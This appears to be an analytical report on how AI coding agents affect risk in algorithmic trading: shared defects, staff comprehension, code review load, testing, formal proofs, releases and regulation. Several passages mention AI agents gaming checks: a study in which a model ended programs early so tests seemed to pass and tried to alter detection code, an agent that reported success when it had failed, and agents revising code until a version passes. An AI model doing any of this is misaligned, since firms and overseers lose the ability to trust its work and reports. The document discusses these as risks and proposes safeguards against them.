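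By making code cheaper to write, coding agents could also reduce how much of it firms share. When writing a program is expensive, many firms buy the same product or use the same free library, and a bug in it reaches all of them. A firm that has an agent write its own version no longer depends on the shared one. Whether this makes the market safer depends on whether the agents' versions differ from one another more than the existing suppliers' products do.

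### Data that could settle it

The dispute is hard to resolve because nobody outside the firms knows which models write which code. The FSB said in October 2025 that market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited. According to A-Team Insight, it has suggested that supervisors record the share of AI systems that come from outside providers and watch for reliance on common pre-trained models. Those measures would miss much AI-written code, because a finished router contains no model to count. Supervisors would have to ask which assistant, and which version of that assistant, wrote each market-facing component.

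They would also need to know whether the defects overlap, which a modern form of Knight and Leveson's experiment could measure without exposing anyone's code. An exchange could prepare a million test messages before introducing a new order type. Each member would run its finished program on them and give the regulator only a list of the messages the program handled wrongly. The regulator could then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent, and see whether firms using the same assistant shared more failures than firms using different ones.

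The comparison needs a group of firms that wrote the code by hand. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, as the students did in 1986, so a high overlap in errors among AI users would not by itself show that AI had increased the overlap.

Incident reports would also help if they named the model behind a faulty change and regulators checked other firms for the same fault. Reports of faults that firms caught before release would be even more useful, because such faults are far more common.

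Waiting for mass failures would take too long. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 new features with 95% confidence, regulators would have to watch about 3,000 features pass without a mass failure. Butler and Finelli made a similar point for NASA about software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The test-message experiment partly avoids this problem because it counts faulty responses, which are much more common than failures that reach the market. It could show that firms' programs share mistakes, but the probability of a market event would remain an estimate.

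## What happens when staff do not understand the code they run

Some defects will get past a firm's tests and limits. While the market is open, staff must then work out which program is at fault, choose whether to repair it, return to an earlier version or disconnect it, and predict how that choice will affect the firm's orders and positions. A programmer who doesn't know a piece of code can take hours to read it, and during an incident the firm may lose millions of dollars before the programmer finds the right file.

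### What understanding is worth in an incident

Suppose a faulty router loses $200,000 a minute. If staff disconnect it at once, the firm pays about $3 million to close its half-finished trades at poor prices. A rollback takes five minutes, so it costs $1 million if it works. If the rollback makes the fault worse, as Knight Capital's did, the loss might double to $400,000 a minute for ten minutes before staff give up and disconnect. The total would be $8 million, including the $3 million to close the trades.

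With these figures, staff should roll back only if they are more than about 71% sure that it will work. If rolling back works in half of all incidents, staff who cannot tell which incidents those are should disconnect every time, at a cost of $3 million. Staff who know the code well enough to tell would pay $1 million half the time and $3 million the rest, an average of $2 million, which saves the firm $1 million per incident.

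How much money staff save by understanding the code depends on the cost of shutting down. If disconnecting the router cost only $500,000, staff should always do that first, even if they don't understand the code. They would still have to understand the fault before switching the router on again. In January 2023, NYSE staff thought at 3:33 a.m. that they had fixed their problem, but about six hours later the exchange skipped its opening auctions.

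### Why the code and its documents are not enough

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, rather than the program text. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why it is written that way, and see how a change would fit the existing design.

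One of Naur's examples was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factory production in real time. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. The programmers who ran the system at individual sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group cleared up easily.

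Naur described a program as dead once the team that understood it has broken up. It can keep running and producing useful results, and nobody notices that the understanding is gone until someone needs to change the program. Knight's Power Peg function fits this description well. If an AI model writes a router and staff approve it after a quick look, there may never have been a team that understood it.

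Naur's evidence was a few cases from his own experience and his colleagues'. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone. That is surely too strong, and he softened it by adding that new programmers would nearly always know something about the original. He advised teams to discard a program whose original team was gone and write a new one. Coding assistants make this much less work than it was in 1985, but a new router brings new defects, and nobody can write and test one in the middle of an incident.

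Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) raises a similar worry about industrial plants. Automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with whatever the designers could not automate, which usually includes stepping in when the automation fails. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent a year only watching a machine is out of practice when they have to take over, which is when the job is hardest.

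Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A programmer called to a trading desk after an alarm doesn't have that time to learn what the system is doing.

Some of her conclusions support the automatic limits that trading firms already use. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If such a response was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", whereas a price function that swallows its errors fails silently.

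Trading firms automated their trading long ago, and their programmers kept their skills by writing the code and fixing its bugs. Coding assistants now automate part of that work. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had gained from manual work, and that later operators would lack them. Similarly, the engineers who now check AI-written code mostly learned by writing code themselves.

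### Experiments on what programmers learn and remember

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether a coding assistant stops people from learning. Anthropic published its own account of the study, though it sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want the result. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

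The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill that matters most in an incident. The assistant saved about two minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
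|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better engineers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came minutes after the task and measured how well people learned something new, so it is weaker evidence about an engineer who has maintained the same router for years.

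Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, set a task closer to fault-finding. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java program by hand, wrote another with help from the open model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third program. One program removed a line break from the end of a text, another calculated grades, and the third calculated invoices. The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a minus in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them. They did not mention this part beforehand, so that participants would not study the code more closely than usual.

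Participants worked 20% faster on code they had written by hand than on code they had generated with the model, and found 11% more of the errors. Only 36% said they understood their handwritten code better. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

These differences are modest, and each program was a single short function. The differences could be much larger in a system of 200,000 lines. They could also shrink after a few months, because people forget their own code too.

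The model was also a chat assistant, much less capable than current coding agents. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent remembered much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot, which is a bad sign for firms moving from chat to agents. However, another experiment Oertel and colleagues list, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

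### How well developers judge their own work with AI

Programmers may not notice when they no longer understand their code, since developers in one trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers did 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

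METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a small slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

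So the slowdown probably no longer applies to current tools. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant here, since people who misjudge their own speed by almost 40 percentage points may also misjudge how well they understand the code. The second trial also shows how quickly people come to depend on the tools. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. One developer who took part finished none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI.

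### Three times the code and the same reviewers

When a programmer does not fully understand a change, the reviewer is the next person who might understand it. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code by giving a second person a reason to read it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes by coding agents in public projects and found that 61% received no review. In projects with both human and agent changes, 71% of agent changes were reviewed, compared with 65% of human changes. Among the reviewed changes, 25% of the human ones and 8% of the agent ones were reviewed only by people. AI tools reviewed the rest, alone or alongside people.

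By the same figures, at least one person reviewed about 30% of all the agent changes in those projects and about 31% of the human ones, so the difference is smaller than it first looks. The reviewers' comments differed more. About a quarter of comments on agent changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human changes.

Fast acceptance is another warning sign. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, among the agents' changes that projects accepted, 57.7% went in within six minutes. Bots probably accepted some of those, and the records do not show which. Public projects can also accept changes that no trading firm would release without a check. But a firm's staff, like everyone else, have less time to check each change as the amount of code grows.

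Suppose five reviewers at a trading firm each spend six hours a week on review, or 30 hours in total. If they receive 60 changes a week, they can spend 30 minutes on each, on average. If the firm then adopts coding agents and output triples to 180 changes, the same 30 hours allow only 10 minutes per change.

Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a serious defect and that reviewers find 60% of these in 30 minutes. If a defect they have not yet found is equally likely to turn up in every minute of reading, they find only 26% in 10 minutes:

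| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 60 | 180 |
| Review hours per week | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 10 |
| Serious defects per week | 3 | 9 |
| Share that reviewers find | 60% | 26% |
| Serious defects that reviewers miss | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Output has tripled, but reviewers now miss five and a half times as many defects. To bring missed defects back to 1.2 a week, the agents' code would need more than 80% fewer serious defects per change than the old code. The alternative is to triple review hours to 90 a week, which would take ten more reviewers.

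The firm could instead spend more of its review time on the riskiest changes. If 30 of the 180 affect the order path and still get 30 minutes each, the other 150 get six minutes each. That is a sensible compromise as long as the firm sorts the changes correctly, but the line that changed `shares` to `lots` in the pension fund example would probably have received only six minutes of review.

Tripled output is at the high end of what people report. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but METR's own staff, who know how often people overestimate this, gave lower estimates for the value of their work than any other group. Epoch AI studied 7,524 accepted changes to OpenAI's public Codex project and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than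 24 hours without AI. Those estimates are rough because three AI models made them, but nobody can have read that much code in a day as carefully as a developer writing it by hand would have.

AI-written changes may also need more attention than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. An AI reviewer could take on some of the work, but it may not help much with serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

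Bulda and Degtiarenko cite a survey of 200 technology leaders by the software company CloudBees, in which 57% named reviewing, testing and deploying code as their main bottleneck and 35% named writing it. Although 92% were confident in AI-generated code, 81% had seen more problems linked to it in live systems. CloudBees sells tools for releasing software, so it gains from these findings.

### What financial firms say they fear

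In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 51% of respondents counted "loss of human oversight & collective forgetting" among the main risks of AI, behind only data privacy and unreliable outputs. In the report, collective forgetting means that an organisation automates a process and then loses the memory and skill to carry it out by hand in a crisis.

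The survey covered 628 organisations: 203 fintech companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among financial firms, 55% worried about this, compared with 42% of regulators. The share was highest among traditional institutions, at 60%. Firms may be better able to see the problem because they know what their own staff can still do.

These figures measure concern, not how often firms have forgotten anything. The question also combined two different problems and covered all uses of AI in finance, including lending and customer service. The Cambridge report adds that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review "near impossible", but this is the report's own judgement, not a survey finding.

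### Code that people wrote and forgot

Firms often did not understand their human-written code either. Knight's programmers left a broken function in the router for seven years, and Citigroup's programmers accidentally switched off a set of safety checks. Staff also leave. If 15% quit each year, 56% of the people who wrote a system will be gone after five years. For the person on call, AI-written code may be no worse than undocumented code written by a colleague who has left.

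A firm can keep the instructions it gave an agent and ask the agent to explain its choices in writing as it works. Naur would object that such notes never record everything, but they could still leave the firm's staff better informed about their code than Knight's staff were about Power Peg.

Using an assistant can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. That would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted a week. People who had used the assistant to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had used it to produce text lost them. The same review reports trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which assistance harmed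 later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Together with Shen and Tamkin's table, these results suggest that a firm has some control over the outcome through how it tells staff to use the tools.

AI assistants help more directly with diagnosis. An assistant can search a large system at any hour, far faster than a person can read it, even if the staff who knew it have left the firm. With access to Knight's code, e-mails and servers, a current model could plausibly have connected the message "Power Peg disabled" to the reused flag before the market opened. But it would have had to be running and checking those e-mails, which Knight's staff also had.

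*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and weakest at telling which of the bugs it reports are real. During an incident, a list of ten suspected bugs, one of them real, can still help a great deal, but only if staff can rule out the other nine.

Some teams have stopped trying to understand the code they run. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found developers who had accepted working code before they understood it, which the study calls comprehension debt. Some of them now hand each bug back to the agent, ask for a fix and rerun their tests. The study rates this response as 53.9% effective. The approach depends entirely on the tests. Knight had no test that would have caught its moved counter, so an agent working this way could have reported that the router was working.

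None of these results comes from a live trading failure, where a diagnosis is worth less the longer it takes. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. An assistant that found the fault in ten minutes would have saved the firm some $350 million, but an employee who disconnected the router after one minute, without knowing what was wrong, would have saved $90 million more.

### When the assistant is wrong or offline

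An AI assistant's mistakes are hardest to spot in code that depends on specialised knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which AI reviewers looked for errors planted in short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook errors in every run, but the detection rate for errors that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function, `interpolate_rate`, used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known ones. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different point and declared the code correct.

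A pricing function that interpolates interest rates the wrong way can look reasonable. Suppose the one-year rate is 4% and the two-year rate is 5%. A straight line between them gives 4.5% for 18 months, but many desks interpolate the logarithm of the bond's price instead, which gives about 4.67%. For a bond that pays $100 million in 18 months, the two methods give prices about $233,000 apart. Someone who knows the desk's convention would see the error at once, but someone who relies on the AI assistant to check the function would be told that it is fine.

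A wrong diagnosis in an incident does more damage if staff act on it. In the router example, rolling back is better than disconnecting at once only if it has at least a 71% chance of working. If the assistant recommends a rollback and such advice is right 60% of the time, following it costs $3.8 million on average, against $3 million for disconnecting. Staff who understand the code can check the advice, but others can only trust it or ignore it, and few firms will have enough incidents to learn how often it is right. An agent that can change the live system is riskier still, because it may report success when it has failed, as Optiver's generic agent did.

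The assistant may also be unavailable when staff need it, because its supplier has an outage or because the firm has cut its own outside connections after suspecting a cyberattack. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in plants where operators had become used to computer displays that might fail in an emergency, and she passed on the suggestion that the most important readings should have their own direct wiring. A trading firm's equivalent would be a kill switch, a position report and a list of recent releases that all work without the assistant. The firm could also keep an open model on its own machines, as Oertel and colleagues did to protect their participants' data, although a small local model would be less capable.

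Practice also protects firms. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. She also warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies. For trading staff, these include knowing which program to disconnect first and how to check the firm's real position.

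Every few months, a firm could plant a fault in a test copy of its router and time its staff's response with the AI assistant, then repeat the test without it, using a different fault. If staff needed six minutes with the assistant and 25 without it, an assistant outage during a real incident that lost $200,000 a minute would cost the firm an extra $3.8 million, unless staff had already disconnected the router.

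## Testing, approving and releasing AI-written changes

Defects are easiest to catch before a release, when nobody has to diagnose them in a live market. A careful release starts with a written specification, followed by code, review, tests, trials on market data and finally trials with small amounts of money. Even a minor change to an order router can show what each step can catch.

A broker is buying 500 shares for a customer. Its router has sent the order to exchange A, where 200 shares have traded and the other 300 are waiting in the order book. The broker wants to add a feature that moves unfilled shares to exchange B after one second.

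A cancellation takes time to reach exchange A. If someone sells the broker the 300 shares before the cancellation arrives, and the router has already ordered 300 more at exchange B, a customer who wanted 500 shares can end up with 800.

### Specification and code

The request "move unfilled shares to exchange B after one second" doesn't cover this case. A programmer who has worked on routers would probably think of it while writing the code. A coding assistant may think of it too, or it may write the simpler version:

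```
faulty:   after 1 second, ask A to cancel and send 300 shares to B
correct:  after 1 second, ask A to cancel
          when A confirms, send the cancelled quantity to B
```

Programmers used to settle many small questions like this one as they typed. When an assistant writes the code, it settles them, often without telling anyone, so the specification has to cover more of them. An easy precaution is to have the assistant list the cases the request leaves open before it writes anything, and to have a person answer them.

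The specification can also be wrong in ways that no assistant would flag. The program that a fund group used to sell 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 did what the group had asked for. Even a precise specification is not enough by itself, since the cheaper models in *MintEval* often wrote faulty programs for strategies that they had described correctly.

### Review and approval

Under the European Commission's RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm that leads to order execution, and each substantial update to one. The firm must also record when it made each material change to its trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

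RTS 6 was written with human programmers in mind. If an AI agent wrote the change, the firm presumably has to name the employee who gave the agent the task. RTS 6 doesn't require firms to record which model wrote the code, but that is worth recording. If a firm finds that one version of an assistant mishandles order cancellations, it can use the record to find everything else that version wrote.

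A reviewer could easily approve the faulty router because the code does what the request says. To find the problem, the reviewer has to ask what happens if a trade arrives between the two actions. Reviewers short of time tend to check whether the code matches the request, and AI-written code usually looks as if it does.

Firms must also tell the traders in charge of an algorithm, and the compliance and risk functions, about any change in what their systems do. In November 2020, a Citigroup release put price limits on the bank's own baskets, and nobody told the trading desk. A firm that triples its releases also triples these notices, and traders may start to dismiss them as Citigroup's traders dismissed pop-ups.

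### Tests that repeat the mistake

If the programmer asks the same assistant to write a test from the same request, the test may look like this:

```
buy 500 shares at A; 200 trade; one second passes
expect: a cancel request at A and an order for 300 shares at B
```

The faulty router passes this test, but the correct one fails because it is still waiting for exchange A to confirm the cancellation, which never happens in the test. The assistant wrote both the code and the test as if cancellations take effect at once. An agent told to make every test pass could replace a correct router with a faulty one.

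Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes misread the request. Tests that catch 80% of such mistakes let four through. If the tests repeat the misreading nine times out of ten, about 18 get through, and the firm's test reports look just as good.

The best remedy is for a person to set rules, called invariants, that must hold whatever the code does. For the router, the shares bought plus the shares still on order must never exceed the customer's order. A testing tool can then generate random sequences of orders, trades, cancellations and delays and check the invariant after every message, which can expose defects nobody thought of beforehand. If a trade overtakes a cancellation in 1% of sequences, the chance that it never happens in 1,000 sequences is about 1 in 23,000.

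Knight Capital broke the counter in 2005 by moving it. The same invariant would have exposed the error if Knight had run any test of Power Peg afterwards. Invariants are also short, so a busy reviewer can read them properly even when the code is long.

Having a different model write the tests has limited benefit, because separate models often make the same mistakes. Changing what the tester reads probably matters more. A second model or team that works from exchange A's technical manual, without seeing the programmer's request or the code, would find that the exchange sends a separate message to confirm a cancellation. If the manual is ambiguous, the coding model and the tester may still both misread it. A separate human team costs far more, so a firm might reserve it for routers and risk checks.

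The agent that writes the code should also be unable to edit the tests. The AFM describes an Anthropic study in which a model trained on programming tasks with exploitable loopholes learned to end programs early so that tests appeared to succeed, and also tried to alter code meant to detect such behaviour. Because the tasks had these loopholes, the study is a poor guide to how often a current agent would cheat on a trading firm's tests, but removing the agent's permission to edit them takes almost no effort.

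### Proving that code meets its specification

Random tests check only a sample of possible cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that the code meets its specification in every case. The proof for the router's invariant is short enough to give in full. Let Q be the number of shares the customer wants, F the number bought so far, and O the number that an exchange could still fill. The invariant is that F + O never exceeds Q.

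- At the start, F and O are both zero, so the claim is true.
- The router sends an order for n shares only if F + O + n is at most Q. Sending it raises O by n, and the claim is still true.
- A trade of n shares lowers O by n and raises F by n, which leaves the sum unchanged.
- A confirmed cancellation lowers O.

Any trading day is a series of these events, so the claim holds in whatever order they come. For the faulty router, the proof fails when the router sends the 300 shares to exchange B. At that moment F is 200 and O is still 300, so the sum would become 800. For real programs, people or models write the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

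*Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) applies this approach to the rules that trading venues use to rank and match orders. One property it examines is consistency, meaning that if order X ranks ahead of Y, and Y ahead of Z, then X should rank ahead of Z. A rule with several conditions on price, size and order type can break this for a few unusual combinations that a tester would be unlikely to try but a tool can find. Passmore and Ignatovich founded a company that sells such a tool, but any venue would want this property.

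These methods have remained rare because they take so much work. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that about 8,700 lines of an operating system's core met their specification, which took roughly 20 person-years.

Language models suit proof writing unusually well because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model can try again. The firm has to trust only the checker and the specification. Jane Street's decision to build a formal methods team suggests that at least one trading firm now thinks the cost worthwhile. This is indirect evidence, though, and a public comparison of costs on real trading code would be much more useful.

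A proof covers only the properties written in the specification. A router that never sends an order satisfies the invariant, and so does one that buys at twice the market price. If a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, it can misread the requirements and still prove that its code matches its specification.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the outside world. If exchange A confirms a cancellation and then reports a late trade in the same shares, the three kinds of event above no longer cover everything that can happen. Nor does proving a program correct show that every server is running it. Even if Knight had proved its new retail code correct, the eighth server would still have run Power Peg.

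### Replaying recorded markets

In a replay, the new version trades against recorded market data. RTS 6 requires firms to use an environment separate from the live one to test whether an algorithm behaves as intended, including in stressed markets. The FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that some replayed stressed periods and quickly added new ones as they occurred. Others used invented scenarios, and some tested too narrow a range. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulations.

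Recorded prices don't react to a trading program's orders, and the simulator has to estimate which orders would have traded. If the simulator cancels orders instantly, the test won't expose an order router that mishandles cancellation delays. The simulator is more likely to have this flaw if the same AI assistant wrote both.

Replay is better at comparing two versions. The firm can run the old and new routers on the same day's data and list every order that differs. With the new feature, only orders that had waited more than a second should differ, so any other difference points to a side effect. A comparison like this should have exposed Citigroup's stray price limits in 2020, if it had included the bank's own baskets.

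A replay of an ordinary day's orders might not have exposed the bank's 2021 mistake, when a cleanup of the router switched off its safety checks. Those checks never trigger on such a day, so removing them doesn't change the results. The replay has to include bad orders, such as duplicates, to show whether the checks still work.

Agents create a new difficulty because they can keep revising code until a version passes. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing a replay by luck. If an agent produces 50 independent faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The firm should therefore hold back some recorded days that the agent never sees, and test on them only once, at the end.

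### Running without sending orders

The new version can then run on live data without sending its orders to the market, which engineers call shadow running. This tests it against current prices, message formats and speeds, which recorded data may not match.

The main danger is that a system affects live trading when everyone believes it does not. NYSE staff made that mistake with their backup system before the skipped auctions of January 2023, and Knight made the reverse mistake in 2011, when a live desk kept using test data. A shadow machine should therefore have no login at any exchange. A setting such as `send_orders = no` is weaker protection because a person or an agent can change it.

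Shadow running can't reveal the router's fault. Exchange A never receives the order, so no trade can overtake a cancellation.

### A small live trial

The fault can therefore survive until the router sends real orders. RTS 6 requires a firm, before it deploys an algorithm, to limit how many instruments and venues the algorithm uses, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The FCA found firms going further by running small pilot trades, which staff examined closely, and then releasing the algorithm slowly in phases. They often gave an old algorithm the same scrutiny when they moved it to a new market.

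The firm should measure a trial's length in events rather than days, and decide beforehand which events the trial must include. Suppose a trade overtakes a cancellation, on average, once in every 200 moves from A to B. A trial with 50 moves has a 78% chance of missing the problem. The router needs about 600 moves for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

The trial stage is probably where frequent AI-written changes strain the process most. AI makes code faster to write and test, but it can't make rare market events happen sooner. With 180 changes in a five-day week and a two-day trial for each, 72 trials would be running at any moment, and staff would struggle to tell which change had caused an odd order. Bundling the changes reduces the number of trials but makes each fault harder to trace. Shorter trials would also reduce the overlap, and would cause no harm until a defect got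 through.

### Full release, rollback and dead code

Knight's release failed at a simple step, copying a file to eight machines. A firm can have each machine calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the program file changes, and refuse to send flagged orders until all the fingerprints match. This check should be separate from the script that copies the files. The separation matters more if an agent wrote or runs that script, since Optiver's generic agent reported success when it had failed. Goldman Sachs's signing requirement is a stronger barrier because a model can't meet it by itself.

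Before a release, a firm needs to test its rollback by running the old version on current orders, which Knight's old version mishandled. Frequent releases can help because each one is small and easy to undo if a fault shows up at once, but a fault that shows up later is harder to deal with. If a firm releases 12 changes a day and finds a problem after three days, it must either undo all 36 changes or remove only the faulty one and risk breaking any of the other 35 that depend on it.

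A rollback can itself be a material change to the live environment, and RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any such change beforehand, in proportion to its size. It makes sense to review the rollback along with the original release, before any losses mount.

Once the firm no longer needs the old version, it should make sure that no orders still carry the old flag, then delete the old code and rerun the tests. It should never use that flag for anything else. Coding agents make this work easier, although DoorDash's agents sometimes made mistakes. Deleting code can also break something, as Citigroup's cleanup did, so a removal needs the same tests and trials as a new feature.

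### Material changes and small changes that add up

No firm will put every change through all these steps, so it matters which changes it counts as material. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include changes to how an algorithm sets price, timing or quantity, and changes to routing, risk thresholds, kill switch logic and data feeds. Firms must test again after a material change, and must timestamp, approve and record it.

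Under this definition, whether a change is material doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many lines it has. Changing `shares` to `lots` is material. A 2,000-line rewrite that leaves behaviour the same might not be, but the firm can know that only by testing it. Since the definition covers changes that *may* alter behaviour, it is safer to treat any AI rewrite of trading logic as material.

ESMA also warns that small changes can accumulate into a material one that nobody has tested. Its warning concerned model recalibration, but code can drift in the same way. If a firm treats a change as material only when it moves the average order size by more than 5%, twenty changes that each raise it by 3% would all count as minor, but together they would make orders 81% larger. If the firm instead compares each version with the last fully tested one, the second change brings the total increase to just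 over 6%, which exceeds the threshold and triggers a full test.

In the FCA's review, most firms had a documented definition of a material change. Some checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. A manager who had to approve 180 changes a week would have 36 each working day, and would probably stop reading them.

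Some of the testing rules might not apply to an AI-written fix to a simple order router, because ESMA doesn't count a program that only chooses a venue as an algorithm. It does count one that slices orders. The review of material changes would still cover the router fix, since it applies to the whole live environment, including order routing, market data and risk controls.

Firms must also validate their trading systems every year. Under the European Commission's rules, the risk function writes the validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. Validation includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm that makes 180 changes a week will make more than 9,000 between validations. The annual report is still useful for checking whether the release process works, but much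 of the code it describes may be replaced within months.

### Who is responsible for AI-written code

A firm that uses another company's algorithm or execution tool remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the EU's rules, according to ESMA's supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading. The firm must understand and control how the algorithm works, and be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA doesn't discuss coding assistants, but the firm would be responsible whether a supervisor treated the assistant as a bought-in tool or its output as the firm's own code. The briefing is not binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

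The requirement that staff understand the firm's algorithms may be the hardest to meet. Under RTS 6, compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. If an agent wrote the router and two people skimmed it, there may be no colleagues with that knowledge, and the firm could break the rule even though the router had never sent a bad order. The FCA found a similar problem with third-party algorithms, where some firms didn't have a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them.

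The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, adds little for now. Its strictest duties fall on a list of high-risk uses, and ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not on it, though the list is subject to annual review. Glah (2026), whose company sells software in this field, reports in *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* that lawmakers in July postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. An ordinary router that a model wrote probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because the finished program contains no model.

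In the United States, FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its December 2025 oversight report, says that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It suggests that firms consider logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. A summary by the law firm Goodwin (2026) lists generating working code among the uses FINRA has seen at its member firms.

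FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is stricter about agents. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests that firms give agents narrow access that excludes trading systems, keep detailed logs of their activity, and have clear authority to shut them down. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Under FINRA's suggestions, a coding agent could write a router but not release it, and an agent could not repair live systems during an incident. The suggestions are not binding, but brokers must follow the Market Access Rule, and the SEC treated a careless release as a breach of that rule in its settled case against Knight.

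In the UK, the FCA's 2025 review created no new requirements and did not discuss AI-written code, although the FCA wanted firms' testing to keep pace with technology. UK firms are still subject to the UK's version of RTS 6.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FMSB, whose members are market participants, thinks existing frameworks already manage many of the risks of AI in trading well, and it currently sees no clear need for separate AI rules. It says every AI model should have a named human owner, and that coders, traders and managers should be accountable for what a machine does, as they are for other electronic trading. It acknowledges that particular safeguards could fall short when AI is used at a larger scale or in new ways.

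The AFM also holds firms fully accountable for their systems but doubts that this is enough. It wants to reassess whether market infrastructure still suits markets shaped by increasingly autonomous models, and to debate whether authorities need more powers to act when interactions between models disrupt trading. The AFM describes its study as exploratory and offers no finished proposal.

Both were writing about models that make trading decisions, but the FMSB's argument also applies fairly well to AI-written code. The duties in RTS 6 apply to changes and orders regardless of who wrote the program, so a firm that releases three times as often has to meet them three times as often.

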